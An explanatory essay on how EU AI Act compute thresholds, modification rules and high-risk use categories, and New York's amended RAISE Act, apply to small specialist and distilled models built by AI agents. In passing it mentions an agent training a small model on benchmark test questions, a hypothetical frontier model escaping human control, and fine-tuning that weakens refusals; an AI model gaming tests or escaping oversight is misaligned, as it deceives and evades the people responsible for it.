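Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations.

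The threshold is only an indication. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations just to transcribe speech is not general-purpose because it does only a narrow set of tasks. A versatile model below the threshold can still be general-purpose.

Most small specialist models start from an existing model, and a separate test applies to them. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification as an indicator of such a change if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A company that becomes a provider this way normally has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. Its duties are heavier if the original model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes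 if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

These rules are current, but they are the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one. The Commission issued the guidelines on 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for them but reports the same 10²³ threshold. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

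### Ten hours on one chip

The guidelines estimate training computing from the hardware with

C = N · L · H · U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is a chip's peak speed, and U is the share of that speed it actually reaches. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 40% of that, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴. An agent that trained for all of PostTrainBench's ten hours would therefore use

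36,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

One third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 2,300 times more. If the chip reached 50% of its peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its example, it would be about 1,900 times more.

However, one third of 10²³ applies only if the company cannot be expected to know how much computing went into the original model and cannot estimate it. In that case, the figure rises to one third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. If the company can be expected to know the amount or can estimate it, it has to use one third of that amount.

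For many open models, an estimate is easy. The guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One of their unnamed examples has 1.7 billion parameters, like the smallest model in PostTrainBench, and trained on 36 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 1.2 × 10²³, or about 8,500 times the ten-hour run. Here the fallback would be stricter than the normal rule. For an original trained with less than 10²³ operations, it would be more lenient.

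A single H100 would need more than two and a half years to reach the fallback figure. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that PostTrainBench assumes, this would cost about $58,000 to $69,000. A medium-sized company could afford that, but it is far more than the $55 that Pioneer Agent's most expensive run cost.

### How the teacher's work counts

Training on synthetic data takes compute both to generate the examples with the teacher model and to train the student on them. For an ordinary model, the guidelines count only operations that directly contribute to updating its parameters, which excludes the compute used to generate the examples.

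To check whether a model has systemic risk, a provider uses a broader total that includes the computing used to generate synthetic data, unless the data are publicly accessible. Discarded examples count, so if a teacher model writes 100 examples and the provider keeps ten, the total includes the computing for all 100. It excludes the computing used to train the teacher model.

The Commission is not entirely consistent about when to count the computing used to generate synthetic data. Its help page describes the 10²³ threshold as a limit on "cumulative" computing, which would include synthetic data for ordinary models as well. The difference hardly matters for a small specialist model. Llama-4-Maverick generated roughly 58,000 examples for the tool-selection study. If each example had 1,000 tokens, and each token took two operations for each of Maverick's 17 billion active parameters, generating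 them took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about a seventh of the computing used in the ten-hour run.

Leaving out the teacher's own training matters much more. A student can acquire abilities that took a frontier developer more than 10²⁵ operations to produce, yet almost none of those operations count toward the student's total. The exclusion is reasonable for a model that sorts messages, which would otherwise face the same rules as the large model it was distilled from. But it makes the total a poor guide to what a distilled model can do.

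The one-third rule has a similar weakness. Even harmless fine-tuning that uses very little computing can weaken a model's refusals. The Commission could still find a significant change then, since the one-third figure is only an indicator, but the calculation would not show that change.

### Duties that depend on use

The AI Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" systems of any size. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The table applies the Act and Mayer Brown's summary of the Commission's May 2026 draft guidance to several small models.

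| What the small model does | Likely status | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts customer messages into "billing", "refund" and "delivery" | Not high-risk | – |
| Finds discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Not high-risk | – |
| Ranks job applicants, with its scores as the main basis for decisions | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Warns of leaks in a gas supply network | Probably high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
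| Detects dangerous faults in a medical device | Probably high-risk | 2 August 2028 |

The provider of a leak detector that fits on a ten-cent chip could therefore have far more legal duties than the provider of a 4-billion-parameter model that sorts messages. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a keyword spotter that only turns up the volume would not be high-risk. The provider of a student model that chats with customers has a lighter duty. Since August 2026, providers have had to design new chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

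Under the draft guidance, a system advertised for broad use counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes the high-risk uses. If a builder writes the product description and calls its student suitable for "any text classification", the description could bring the company under rules that nobody at the company had considered. A person should check that claim before release.

A buyer can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing a model's purpose, for example if an employer retrains a message sorter to rank job applicants. The original provider would normally have to help, unless it had expressly ruled out such a change, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

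The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and a year later for products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether automatic retraining, as in Pioneer's repair loop, would end that exemption.

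### Overseeing the training and overseeing the use

Article 10 of the Act requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The provider must also check the data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. These rules don't ban synthetic data or require a person to write the examples.

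An automated build could still have trouble meeting these requirements. Pioneer Agent's mixture of ordinary and deliberately difficult examples may train a good student without resembling the cases the student will handle in use. The provider would have to justify the mixture and test the student on representative data. Text-to-LoRA poses a harder problem because its adapters have no dataset of their own for a regulator to examine.

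Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires that people be able to monitor a high-risk system while it is in use. The organisation using the system must assign this work to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule doesn't require anyone to supervise the model's training, so a provider could let an agent collect the data and train a high-risk model unattended, as long as the result met the other requirements.

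Overseeing a model in use cannot replace checking it during development. Suppose a model learns from its builder's data to take a few points off the score of every applicant with a gap in employment. A recruiter who sees one plausible score at a time is unlikely to notice. Before release, someone could have found the problem in an afternoon by comparing the average scores of applicants with and without gaps.

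Other duties bring people back into the process indirectly. Before release, the provider must assess whether the system meets the requirements and formally declare that it does. It must also have a quality management system that sets out who is accountable for what, and keep its documentation for ten years. The provider therefore remains responsible for the sixth decision, approving release, even if software prepares all the evidence. A substantial change can require a new assessment, which is hard to reconcile with a system that retrains a model and deploys it without human approval.

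### New York dropped its rule on distilled models

New York's RAISE Act originally covered some models because of the model they were distilled from. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or one distilled from such a model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The definition of distillation required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a model that only sorts messages would have been exempt regardless of its computing cost.

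Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed both the distillation clause and a separate $100 million cost threshold for frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law now covers a distilled model only if it is itself a foundation model, meaning a broadly capable one, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about seven million times as many as the ten-hour run used.

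According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it into line with California's law. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, so the law's duties are not yet in force.

From then on, every developer of a frontier model must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenues above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3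 million for later ones.

A company that only makes small specialized models has none of these duties, though the developer of the large model that builds them may. If a frontier model escaped human control during a training run and someone was injured as a result, its developer would have to report the incident. The developer would not have to report an agent for training a small model on test questions.

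Removing the distillation rule probably made little difference to small models, because $5 million is a very high threshold for them. DeepSeek trained its largest distilled model, with 70 billion parameters, on two or three passes through 800,000 examples. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, the training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. On H100s at $3 an hour, that would cost less than $10,000. Generating the examples would cost extra, but the total would almost certainly be far below $5 million.

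### Regulating by computing, origin or use

Computing is the easiest of these criteria to apply. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a high threshold spares small companies the paperwork. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and distillation makes it a worse one, because a student gets much of the benefit of its teacher's training with very little computing of its own. The one-third rule is much better as a way to exempt ordinary fine-tuning than as evidence that a modified model is safe.

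A rule based on origin would address this, since a student can inherit its teacher's abilities, mistakes and sometimes hidden preferences. The EU already has a limited version, in which the Commission treats a model that its own developer keeps working on after the main training run as the same model, with the same duties. Origin is much harder to establish when the teacher and student come from different companies, and a builder may combine several teachers with public datasets of unknown authorship. New York's condition of "similar or equivalent capabilities" would also have been difficult to judge, but a rule without it would cover even a model that learned from Claude only to sort messages.

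Use is the best criterion for most small specialist models, because the harm from a wrong label depends on what someone does with it. This criterion also applies equally whether a person or an agent trained the model. But the EU's version relies on the provider's description of the model's purpose and on a list of sensitive areas that lawmakers have to keep up to date. The duties for recruitment and similar uses also do not take effect for another year.

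All three criteria can miss the small biological models that Claude Opus 5 built in two hours. Training one takes far too little computing to reach any threshold, New York no longer has a rule on origin, and designing biological sequences is not among the EU's eight sensitive areas. The RAISE Act covers the risk that a frontier model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, so the law may apply more readily to the builder's conduct than to the small models themselves.
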